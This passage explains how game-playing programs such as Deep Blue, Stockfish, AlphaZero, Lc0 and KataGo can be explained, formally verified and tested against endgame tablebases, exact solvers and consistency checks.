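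The designers give a simpler explanation. Murray Campbell told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the machine had been considering a move that would prolong the game but switched to another at the last second. "Due to a bug in the program, unfortunately, it had played a random move," he said. Hsu gives more detail in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted in an online discussion with the chess programmer Robert Hyatt (Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*). Deep Blue had been about to play its rook to f5. The bug involved how the program handled its time limit, and it had already made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match. Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it that night.

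The designers seem to have worried about unsound search. A post in the same discussion says that they had null-move pruning in the program for years but kept it switched off because it introduces errors. The bug, however, was in the time handling, which theorems about alpha-beta do not cover.

There is much better evidence for the bug than for the move's effect on Kasparov, which is disputed. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and so missed the draw in the second game, but he admits he doesn't know whether this is true. Kasparov replied through his spokesman, Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no impact on him. Hyatt calls the theory idle speculation. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, quotes Silver's claim that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Although Friedel was on Kasparov's team, he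 leaves readers to judge.

Kasparov may not have been the only expert to read too much into the move. According to another contributor to the discussion, Hyatt at first doubted there had been a bug and suggested that the rook move might have been the best Deep Blue could find, which would have required an extremely deep search. He changed his mind after seeing the passages from Hsu's book.

### What a principal variation explains

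Greengard says that a different move unsettled Kasparov. In the second game, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to win material by playing its queen to b6. Instead it played a quiet bishop move to e4. Kasparov thought only the world's top players could find that move, and he suggested that people had intervened.

IBM later published the machine's log. As Hyatt quotes it, the queen move scored 53 and 55 in successive searches. In the next, deeper search its score fell to 32, and the bishop move, which scored 37, replaced it. Schaeffer and Plaat give a similar account, in which the queen move would have won material but given Kasparov significant compensation. The log is good evidence that an ordinary search produced the move.

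The log is less helpful in showing what was wrong with the queen move. It prints a principal variation for the bishop move, but for the queen move in that last search it gives only the lower score, without the line that caused the drop. Deep Blue's designers had the same difficulty. When IBM's publicist suggested in the 1996 interview that they explain some of the machine's moves, Campbell replied that this was hard with a search of about 20 billion moves, and Hsu added that they could see only one line.

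A principal variation shows the play that the program expects, but not why the alternatives are worse. In the four-ply search with 35 moves per position, proving the result requires at least 2,449 final positions, and the principal variation leads to only one of them. A user can examine a particular alternative by playing it and starting a new search, which will usually give a line that refutes it.

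The printed line may also be incomplete, for example because the program took a score from its transposition table instead of searching the moves behind it. Stockfish began to print the full line to checkmate as soon as it announces a forced mate only in version 17, according to its notes for version 17.1.

### What a score sheet explains

A hand-written evaluation can print a score sheet that lists the value of each term, of which Stockfish's had 13. Suppose the program can choose between two moves, and the lines it expects end in these positions:

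| | After move A | After move B |
|---|---|---|
| Material | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| King safety | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Mobility | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The program plays A, and the sheet shows that it has accepted a less safe king in return for a pawn. This accurately explains the difference between the two scores, and a chess player can use it. But the scores belong to positions several moves ahead, and only the search can show why play should lead there. The sheet also doesn't justify the numbers, some of which came from automatic tuning.

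The names of the evaluation terms can also mislead. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the hand-written evaluation with the neural network in Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both. In positions where the two disagreed about which side was clearly better, the hand-written king-safety term often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack by a rook or queen. A user who read "king safety: −0.6" would have known exactly what the program calculated, but that value was not a reliable measure of how safe the king was.

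### Dividing up the network's score

NNUE produces a single score without showing how much each feature of the position contributed, so researchers have tried to reconstruct that breakdown. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a weighted sum of the 13 hand-written terms to the network's scores on 100,000 positions. They then used Shapley values to estimate each term's contribution. A term's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total, over all the orders in which the terms could be added.

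Material contributed most to both evaluations, with 0.57 for the hand-written one and 0.41 for the network, on a scale where 1 means the terms account for all the variation in the scores. King safety contributed 0.086 to the hand-written evaluation and 0.019 to the network's. But the network assessed attacks on the king better than the hand-written evaluation did, so the researchers do not conclude that it ignores the king. It seems to measure king safety in a way that none of the 13 terms matches. The network also recognised some forks and promotion threats without search.

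The paper says that the terms together explain less than half of the variation in the network's scores. But the network's Shapley values, which should add up to the share that the terms explain together, total about 0.75, so the exact share is uncertain. On either figure, a score sheet using only these terms would leave out a substantial part of what the network calculates.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) instead divides Stockfish's score among the pieces on the board. The method removes the pieces in many combinations, has Stockfish 17.1 search each resulting position for a tenth of a second, and converts each score into White's chance of winning. Each piece's share is again a Shapley value. The shares add up to the difference between White's chance of winning in the full position and 0.5, the value of a board with only the two kings.

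In one example, White has two rooks against Black's queen and the chances are equal. Each rook's share is +0.28 and the queen's is −0.56, so they cancel and White's chance stays at 0.5. The queen's share is an average of its effects with different numbers of rooks on the board. Adding the queen lowers White's chance from 50% to 1.7% with no rooks, from about 98% to 28% with one, and from 99.7% to 50% with both. Removing the queen from the actual position would therefore raise White's chance by about 0.50, not 0.56. Spinnato warns against reading a piece's share as the effect of removing it.

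The method can still reveal something a player might overlook. In another example, it counts a white pawn in Black's favour because the pawn blocks a checkmate that White could give in several of the altered positions. But the explanation depends on positions that may never arise in the game. If Stockfish cannot evaluate one of them even after the method switches the side to move, the method scores it as a draw. The method also becomes impractical with more than about 14 pieces besides the kings, while a game starts with 30.

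The kings get no share of the score because Stockfish cannot score a board without them. Spinnato gives the example of a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov in which the best move was to move the king aside.

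## What can be proved about a learned player?

AlphaZero chooses its moves with ordinary code and a neural network. The code guarantees a few things whatever the network outputs. Anything more requires a proof about the network. The network's parameters came from training, so there is no description to check them against line by line. Researchers have built tools for such proofs that work well on some aircraft software. In chess and Go, the main difficulty is stating what the proof should show.

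### What holds whatever the network outputs

AlphaZero would play legal chess even if its network's parameters were random, because legality depends only on the rules code. That code also recognises checkmate, so a search can prove that a position is won or lost. The search that DeepMind described for AlphaZero doesn't do this, because it averages a checkmate with the other results. Suppose a move has 99 visits with an average value of 0.5, and the hundredth visit finds a reply that checkmates the program. The average falls only to 0.485, although the move loses by force. Later visits will lower it further, but only if there is time for them.

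In 2008 Mark Winands, Yngvi Björnsson and Jahn-Takeshi Saito published a version of MCTS that avoids this. It marks finished games as won or lost and passes the marks up the tree by the same rule that builds a tablebase. Lc0 has a similar option. If the rules code is correct, such a mark is a proof, regardless of any errors in the network. But the network still guides the search, which can only prove a mate it reaches, and Lc0 never reached the one in Plaskett's puzzle.

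### Does the search find the best move in the end?

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a convergence theorem for UCT, a form of MCTS that adds a bonus proportional to √(ln N / n) to each move's average. As the number of simulations grows, the probability that UCT chooses a wrong move falls to zero. The theorem requires that games end after a limited number of moves, results lie in a fixed range, and the bonus is large enough. Devavrat Shah, Qiaomin Xie and Zhi Xu later pointed out that the proof was incomplete because it assumed that averages inside the tree converge faster than they may. They proved a similar result for a bonus that grows as a power of N instead of its logarithm.

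AlphaZero's bonus, c · P · √N / (1 + n), also grows as a power of N, but it depends on the policy's prior P, which neither theorem covers. For a finite game without chance, such as chess, a short argument shows that this rule converges too, as long as every legal move has a prior above zero:

1. The search never abandons a move for good. If it did, n would stay fixed for that move while √N kept growing, and the move's score would eventually exceed all the others.
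2. Bad moves get a shrinking share of the visits. If a move is worse than the best one by a gap g, the search visits it only while its bonus makes up for the gap, so n stays below roughly c · P · √N / g. As N grows, this becomes a negligible fraction of N, even though c slowly grows as well.
3. The average value of a position therefore approaches the value of its best move. At the end of the game the rules give exact results, and working backwards from there, every average approaches the minimax value.

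AlphaZero meets the condition on the priors in principle, because the formula that turns its network's outputs into probabilities never gives exactly zero. However, a computer may round a tiny one down to zero. The program would also need enough memory for the whole tree.

The guarantee is of little use in a real game. Suppose the best move so far has an average of 0.5, and the policy gives the winning move a prior of 0.0001. With c at 2.5 and unvisited moves counted as draws, the search first tries the winning move when 2.5 × 0.0001 × √N exceeds 0.5, which takes four million visits. AlphaZero would need just over a minute to visit the current position that many times, and positions deeper in the tree get only a fraction of those visits. In 2007, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed worst-case trees for UCT, in which the number of simulations it needs is an exponential of an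 exponential, and so on, with about one exponential for each ply.

### How to verify a neural network

A proof about a network usually shows that, for every input in a given region, the output meets a given condition. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

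A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If we knew which sums were positive, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods would settle the question quickly. But each sum can be positive or not, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

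A simple example is a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output y. The first unit computes a = max(0, x), the second computes b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1.

Verifiers often start with bound propagation, which computes the range of possible values one layer at a time, starting from the input. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. The range is too wide because it allows a and b to both be 1, which no x can produce.

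The verifier can now split the problem at the first unit:

- If x is at least 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is at most 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every x, so the property holds. If the limit had been 0.8 instead of 1.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.9. Two units have four combinations of states, but one split was enough here because fixing the first unit's state also fixed the second's.

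*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the work in a similar way and verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Its solver treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only when these corrections fail, and many units never need to be split.

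They also proved that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. One set of problems in the 2026 verification competition shows why this is hard. Its designer turned logical formulas into small networks so that a formula has a solution exactly when some input produces a certain output. A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly.

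### What the tools can handle now

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools. The best ones combine bound propagation on graphics processors with case splits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties state that small changes to an image, whether to one pixel, several or all of them, do not change the network's answer.

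AlphaZero's network is smaller than that. DeepMind described 19 blocks of two layers, each with 256 filters, which works out at about 23 million parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition also included two small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided only 123 of the 200 problems about them within the time limit. Lc0 has since moved to transformers.

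Verifiers can be wrong. A tool that refutes a property supplies a counterexample that anyone can run through the network, but it supplies nothing comparable when it reports a proof. The organisers name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers had produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. A false proof there would be hard to detect, because the designers of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

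### Aircraft that avoid each other

The best-known success of network verification involves ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft and calculated the best advice for each situation by working backwards, much as a program builds a tablebase. The resulting table filled more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's onboard computers, so researchers at Stanford trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes.

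Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are at the same height. It has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

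Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes in the measurements do not change the advice. Their full list has ten properties. The competition checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools decided all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and refuting 47.

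Most of the refuted cases concern the property that "clear of conflict" must not get the worst of the five scores when the intruder is distant and much slower. A network that violates this property would order an unnecessary turn, which is much less serious than a missed warning. Testing at sample points could easily have missed some of these failures, and it could not have proved the other 139 properties.

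These properties cover one piece of advice at a time. To show that two aircraft never collide, a proof would have to follow the whole encounter, in which each turn changes the network's next inputs. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) shows that, for networks that act repeatedly in this way, an algorithm can always settle such questions over a fixed number of steps. Without a limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case.

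### Why chess and Go are different

Engineers could write down properties for ACAS Xu because they know what good advice is in simple situations. One property can cover infinitely many inputs where the intruder is distant, because the same advice is right for all of them. In chess, the useful thing to prove would be that a program plays well, but nobody has a short rule for good play that applies to every position.

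There is an exact definition of perfect play, which Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, writes as

−v(T(s, σ(s))) = v(s) for every position s

Here σ(s) is the move that the program plays in position s, T gives the position after that move, and v is the minimax value for the side to move. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. The equation requires that the program never play a move that worsens its result against perfect play. We can check this only with the minimax values, which nobody knows for most chess positions.

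AlphaZero almost certainly fails this specification of perfect play. It lost 6 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, AlphaZero made a losing mistake in each of those six games. Users would therefore learn nothing new from a verifier's result that it is not perfect. Whether it meets a weaker requirement, such as winning most games against strong opponents, depends on the opponents, so that should be tested by playing games.

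Verifiers can prove that an image classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly, but this kind of property doesn't help much in chess either. A chess program's input consists mostly of zeros and ones that mark which piece stands where, so changing these numbers slightly gives something that is not a chess position. The smallest real change, such as moving a pawn one square, gives a different position, which may have a different result. In the zugzwang position with two kings and two blocked pawns, changing only the side to move turns a win into a loss.

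Some narrower properties are easy to state. A Go network should give a position and its mirror image the same value, and a chess network should prefer a move that checkmates at once. The competition's new specification language can express the mirror-image property because it lets a property refer to several runs of the same network. But the property should hold for all legal positions, which do not form a simple region of the input space. Letting every input range from 0 to 1 also includes impossible boards, such as one with half a knight on f3, and a counterexample on such a board does not show that the network fails on a legal position.

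A proof about the network would not be enough to prove a property of the chosen move, because the move also depends on the search. At 60,000 positions a second, a one-minute search uses up to 3.6 million network evaluations, and each one influences where the search looks next. A game of chess always ends, so verifying the move is decidable in principle, but a verifier would have to analyse millions of linked copies of the network.

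### Checking every position

In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the minimax values and check the equation at every position. Garrido Merchán did this with networks that had no training. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote their weights from the rules of each game.

This is possible because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If two inputs are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as an "and". The model combined such units to detect conditions such as "this move completes a line", and used very different weights to rank them by importance. Where this ranking still gave a wrong move, the model usually added a unit that detects that exact position and overrides the rest.

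The model built ten networks, and six of them passed a check of every reachable position:

| Game | Positions | Stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two piles | 64 | 57 |
| Noughts and crosses | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and boxes, 2×2 | 4,095 | 556 |
| Connect Four, 4×5, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 |
| Othello, 4×4 | 53,651 | 2,537 |

Nim needs no exceptions because a short rule gives the best move. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, a position is lost for the player to move exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. A small network can calculate this. Wythoff's game also has a mathematical rule, but it involves an irrational number, and the network had to store the answers.

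The Connect Four check took about 100 seconds. The check doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so it would work equally well for a trained network on the same board. But at the same speed, checking the 10^47 positions of chess would take about 3 × 10^36 years, even if someone supplied all the minimax values.

Two of the other networks play chess endgames, in which White has a king and either a rook or a queen against a lone king. These endgames have few enough positions to check each one against a table of perfect play. Garrido Merchán also ran 3,000 full games with each network, against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for it:

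| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Legal moves | 100% | 100% |
| Finds an immediate checkmate | 84.9% | 100% |
| Brings checkmate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Wins the full game | 0.57% | 9.13% |

In every position, the queen network never plays an illegal move, misses an immediate checkmate, gives away its queen or causes an avoidable stalemate. Yet it wins fewer than one game in ten. In the rest, it makes safe but aimless moves until it reaches the move limit. Properties that cover only one move ahead are easy to state and check, but a network that satisfies all of them may still be unable to carry out a plan.

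Claude Opus 5, another model given the same task, built a second pair of networks that store the distance to checkmate for every position. These networks force checkmate from every position, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. A network can therefore play perfectly without looking ahead, but these networks needed a stored answer for every position, which would be impossible for the whole of chess. AlphaZero instead works out such plans by searching during the game, and a proof about its network alone would not cover that search.

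The remaining two networks play Connect Four and Othello on full-sized boards, which have too many positions to check. They beat random players in between 86% and nearly 100% of games, but lost all 1,600 games against alpha-beta programs that searched three or four plies. Garrido Merchán attributes the losses to the networks' lack of search. But the opponents also had their own evaluation functions, so the games do not isolate the effect of search. Claude Opus 5's network for full-sized Connect Four won about 27% of its games against a different four-ply program, which suggests that the quality of the evaluation matters too.

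An exhaustive check can also contain the same mistake as the program it checks. In a repeat of the rook endgame, a fresh copy of Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both a network and the program for testing it. Both were written as if the lone king could never capture an undefended rook. The network passed the check of single moves at every position, and the error showed up only when the model played out full games.

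### Replacing the network with something simpler

Another approach is to copy the network's behaviour into a form that is easier to verify. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, produces a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. The method fits a tree to examples of the network's choices. It then lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to the larger set of examples. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong choice would lead to a much worse result.

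The researchers proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they came from. But these tasks have only a few inputs, such as the position and speed of a ball, and simple tests on those inputs are enough to choose good actions.

A board game can require a very large decision tree even when the correct rule is short. In Nim with three piles of up to seven objects, nine binary digits describe the position. Changing any one digit of a lost position makes it a won one, so a tree that tests one digit at a time must test all nine to identify a lost position. It therefore needs a separate branch for each of the 64 lost positions. With piles of up to 1,023, the same rule would require more than a million such branches.

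A tree copied from AlphaZero's policy would also play without search. AlphaGo Zero's network lost more than 2,000 Elo points when it played without search, and a tree that only approximates such a network would probably be weaker still. Users could keep the original player for its strength, but the proof about the tree would not apply to it.

People can also write a checkable player from the start. *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (Berzack and Katz, 2025) describes one for full-sized Connect Four, built with the help of language models. It consists of small, separate rules that a person can read, such as one that blocks moves into a full column. It beat three alpha-beta programs, one of them advertised as unbeatable. Formal checks confirmed that it follows the rules of the game and that it always wins after several fixed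 sequences of opening moves. It plays first, and the first player can force a win in Connect Four, but nobody has proved that this program always wins from the empty board. Computers solved the game by brute force long ago, but according to Berzack and Katz, nobody yet knows how to solve it with rules that people can understand.

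## How can a player be tested when it is stronger than its testers?

Nobody can prove that AlphaZero plays well, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to test it. When chess programs were weaker than their testers, a strong player could go through a game and point out the mistakes. Today, when a grandmaster disagrees with the program, the grandmaster is usually wrong. Testers can still play matches, or try the program on positions where a tablebase or an exact solver gives the correct answer. Where nobody knows the correct answer, they can check whether the program's answers are consistent with each other.

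### Match results and Elo ratings

An Elo rating summarises a player's results in one number. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. For a lead of 200 points, E is 0.76. After each game the rating changes by K · (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant. If K is 10, the favourite in this example gains 2.4 points for a win but loses 7.6 for a defeat. The rating stops drifting once actual scores match expected scores on average.

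The same formula converts a match score into a rating difference. AlphaZero scored 57.45% in its 1,000 games against Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44 to 60. Shorter matches give much wider intervals. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* calls Stockfish's 53.5 to 46.5 victory over Lc0 in 100 games "convincing". That score corresponds to a lead of 24 points, but the interval runs from −18 to 67, so Lc0 could still have been the stronger player.

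With enough games a rating becomes precise, but it is still an average over the positions that came up against those opponents. If a flaw turns a win into a loss in one game out of 10,000, the program's average score drops by 0.0001, which is equivalent to about 0.07 Elo points. The Stockfish project needs about 80,000 games to confirm a gain of 2 points. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting this flaw would take more than 60 million. An opponent who knew about the flaw might trigger it in every game, as opponents trained to find such errors have done in Go.

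A mistake doesn't affect the result if the opponent fails to exploit it, but games can still prove that a player is imperfect. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk about work at the University of Alberta, Haque, Husna and colleagues point out that when these programs play themselves, each side wins some of the games. With perfect play, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, so the programs must be making mistakes, though the results don't show which moves were wrong.

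### Chess endgames

To find individual mistakes, testers need an oracle, an independent source of the correct answer. Tablebases provide one for chess positions with up to seven pieces. In the thesis *On the Road to Perfection?*, which extends a paper with Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller, Haque (2021) tested Lc0 on six four-piece endgames, such as king and queen against king and rook. Lc0 chose a move in every distinct position where legal moves lead to different results, 20.6 million in total. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A harder test used 830,716 positions from a 1% sample of the endgame of king, queen and rook against king and queen.

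Haque compared two networks from the same training run, an early one with a rating of 1,717 and a much later one with 3,062. The table shows how often Lc0 made a mistake:

| Simulations per move | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 10.0% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.001% | 0.052% |
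| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Training and search both greatly reduced mistakes. The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak one with 1,600 simulations. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made only 89 mistakes in all the four-piece positions. Its error rate in the five-piece endgame was more than 60 times as high. Haque concludes that Lc0 plays less accurately as the number of pieces grows, but this conclusion rests on a single five-piece endgame, chosen partly because it contains difficult positions. No tablebase exists for the middle game, when most pieces are on the board.

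The test also scores each move separately, so a player could get a perfect score by always keeping a winning position without ever completing the win. Similarly, Garrido Merchán's queen network never gave its queen away but rarely forced checkmate.

In some positions, Lc0's search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy slightly favoured the pawn move, by 35.6% to 34.8%, but the value output was higher after the king move, at 0.146 against 0.105, so the search at first chose the king move. In the winning line, both pawns become queens, and White then gives three checks that win Black's queen. The value output rose close to 1 only near the end of this line, so Lc0 did not choose the pawn move until it had run about 2,700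 simulations.

More search can also make a player's choice of move worse for a long time. In one five-piece position, Lc0 chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to moves that only draw. It returned to a winning move after 80,187 simulations.

The length of a win predicts such failures poorly. In the longest win of the five-piece endgame, where checkmate takes 131 plies, Lc0 found a winning move immediately. Without search, the network did worst at distances to checkmate that few positions share, even when those distances were short. Such positions may have been rare in its training games, but Haque did not analyse those games.

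Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran a similar test on both programs, using 17 endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Lc0's made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of these mistakes look basic. When White had a queen and a rook against a pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in won positions came while White was attacking the pawn, which human players usually take.

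The researchers also tested both programs on four sets of endgame positions, letting each search 400 positions per move. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Lc0 remained ahead. But the equal limit makes this an unfair comparison of the complete programs, because Stockfish relies on searching many more positions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that the same version of Stockfish needs to search about 81,000 positions per move to match Lc0 searching 400.

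### Go endgames

Go has no comparable tablebases, because the board fills up during the game instead of emptying. But late in a game, the stones may divide the board into regions that no longer affect each other. A solver can then calculate the exact value of each region and combine these values to find the best move on the whole board. The method comes from combinatorial game theory, which studies games made up of independent parts. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) used puzzles with such independent regions to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which is based on AlphaZero.

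The Alberta talk reports a match between KataGo and the solver from 120 positions in which White can win by half a point. The solver won all 120 games as White. When KataGo played White, searching 100 positions per move, it won 109 games and lost 11.

Increasing the search to 100,000 positions or more improved results on the puzzles only slightly and inconsistently. In one position, the policy assigned a probability of 10% to the only winning move, and 35%, 17% and 11% to three losing ones. The search switched between the losing moves and had still not chosen the winning one after 200,000 positions. It estimated the chance of winning at 30–34%, although the win was certain with perfect play.

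KataGo probably makes such mistakes less often in ordinary games than 11 losses in 120 suggest, because all the positions come from nine puzzles in which half a point decides the game. The puzzles are adapted from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. But they reveal errors that a match against people might never show, since a human opponent would have to find the right moves to exploit them.

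### Connect Four and Chomp

In smaller games, an oracle can check every move from the start of the game. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style players on full-sized Connect Four and on Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it and every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

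The first player can always win at Chomp on a board with more than one square. Either taking only the bottom-right square wins, or the second player has a winning reply to it. In the second case, the first player can start with that reply instead, because it removes the bottom-right square anyway. This proves that a winning first move exists but not which one it is, so the oracle has to calculate it.

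Kong and colleagues also trained a second version of each player with an extra term in the loss, which pulls the policy towards the oracle's best moves. Self-play and search stayed the same. They then had each player play 60 games against itself, and also tested it on positions reached by random moves. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for training with oracle data:

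| | Moves matching the oracle | Games without a mistake | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5%, 84.9% | 0, 0 | 59%, 77% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9%, 94.8% | 0, 34 | 50%, 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4%, 100% | 0, 60 | 40%, 83% |

The ordinary players usually made their first mistake within the first two moves. In one recorded Connect Four game, the player opened in the sixth column, which loses against perfect play, instead of the middle column, which wins. Kong and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero plays strongly but does not keep to optimal play.

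The Connect Four figures exaggerate the problem because the oracle there counts a winning move as a mistake if another move wins faster. The second player's second move in the recorded game is an example. Haque's tablebase test would have accepted it.

Kong and colleagues also trained their players on very few games, 14,000 for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero reached an optimal strategy for Connect Four when trained on 7.5 million games. The results of Kong and colleagues are therefore better evidence about lightly trained players than about what the method can achieve.

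Oracle data helped a lot, but the player that made no mistake in 60 full games on the 10×11 Chomp board still chose wrong moves in 6 of 35 random positions. It may have learned the positions that arise in its own games without learning how to play the others.

The experiment also shows how game results can hide mistakes. In 814 positions from the ordinary player's Connect Four games, the side to move would have lost against perfect play, but it won from 117 of them because the other side later made a mistake. Self-play training uses the results of such games, so the network learns to rate some lost positions as wins.

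### Plaskett's puzzle

A composed puzzle gives testers the correct answer for a single position. In Plaskett's puzzle, Stockfish found the forced checkmate after searching 1.9 billion positions, while Lc0 searched 60 million and did not find it. By one measure, Lc0 used about 34 times as much computing power, according to Maharaj and colleagues. That measure uses the search speeds at a 2021 computer championship, where Stockfish searched about 1,084 times as many positions per second as Lc0.

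Puzzle composers look for exactly the kind of move that players overlook, so a failure like this is weak evidence about ordinary play.

Puzzle answers can be wrong too. In the original version of this one, Stockfish's main line included an escape from checkmate that the composer had missed, though White still wins.

### Consistency checks

For most positions in chess and Go there is no oracle to give the true value, but it is often clear that two positions must have the same value. Suppose a tester swaps the colours of all the pieces in a chess position, flips the board and gives the move to the other side. The player to move still faces the same problem. If a program scores one position at 0.6 and the other at 0.1, the two errors must add up to at least 0.5, whatever the true value is. At least one score is therefore off by 0.25 or more, although the tester can't tell which.

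Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, the sine of an angle x must equal the sine of 180° − x, so they can test a program that calculates sines by comparing its results for the two angles, without knowing the correct value.

Fluri and colleagues used four checks on chess programs:

- Swapping the colours, as above, should not change the score.
- If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either.
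- If a player has only one legal move, the score should be the same before and after it.
- After the program's own recommended move, the score should stay nearly the same.

They allow small differences in the last check, because a position becomes less uncertain as the game goes on. For the rotation check they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces. For each of the others they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Lc0 evaluated 400 positions in each search and gave scores from −1 to 1. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

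| | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large mismatches were rare, occurring in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Lc0 estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate. The researchers found this blunder by comparing Lc0's two estimates, without having to judge the position themselves.

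More search reduced the mismatches but did not eliminate them. After recommended moves, the share with a mismatch above 0.05 fell from 53.9% with a single evaluation to 19.5% with 400 and 6.5% with 3,200. The share with a mismatch above 0.25 fell from 11.2% to 0.2% and then to 0.03%. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 evaluations cut the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the mismatch.

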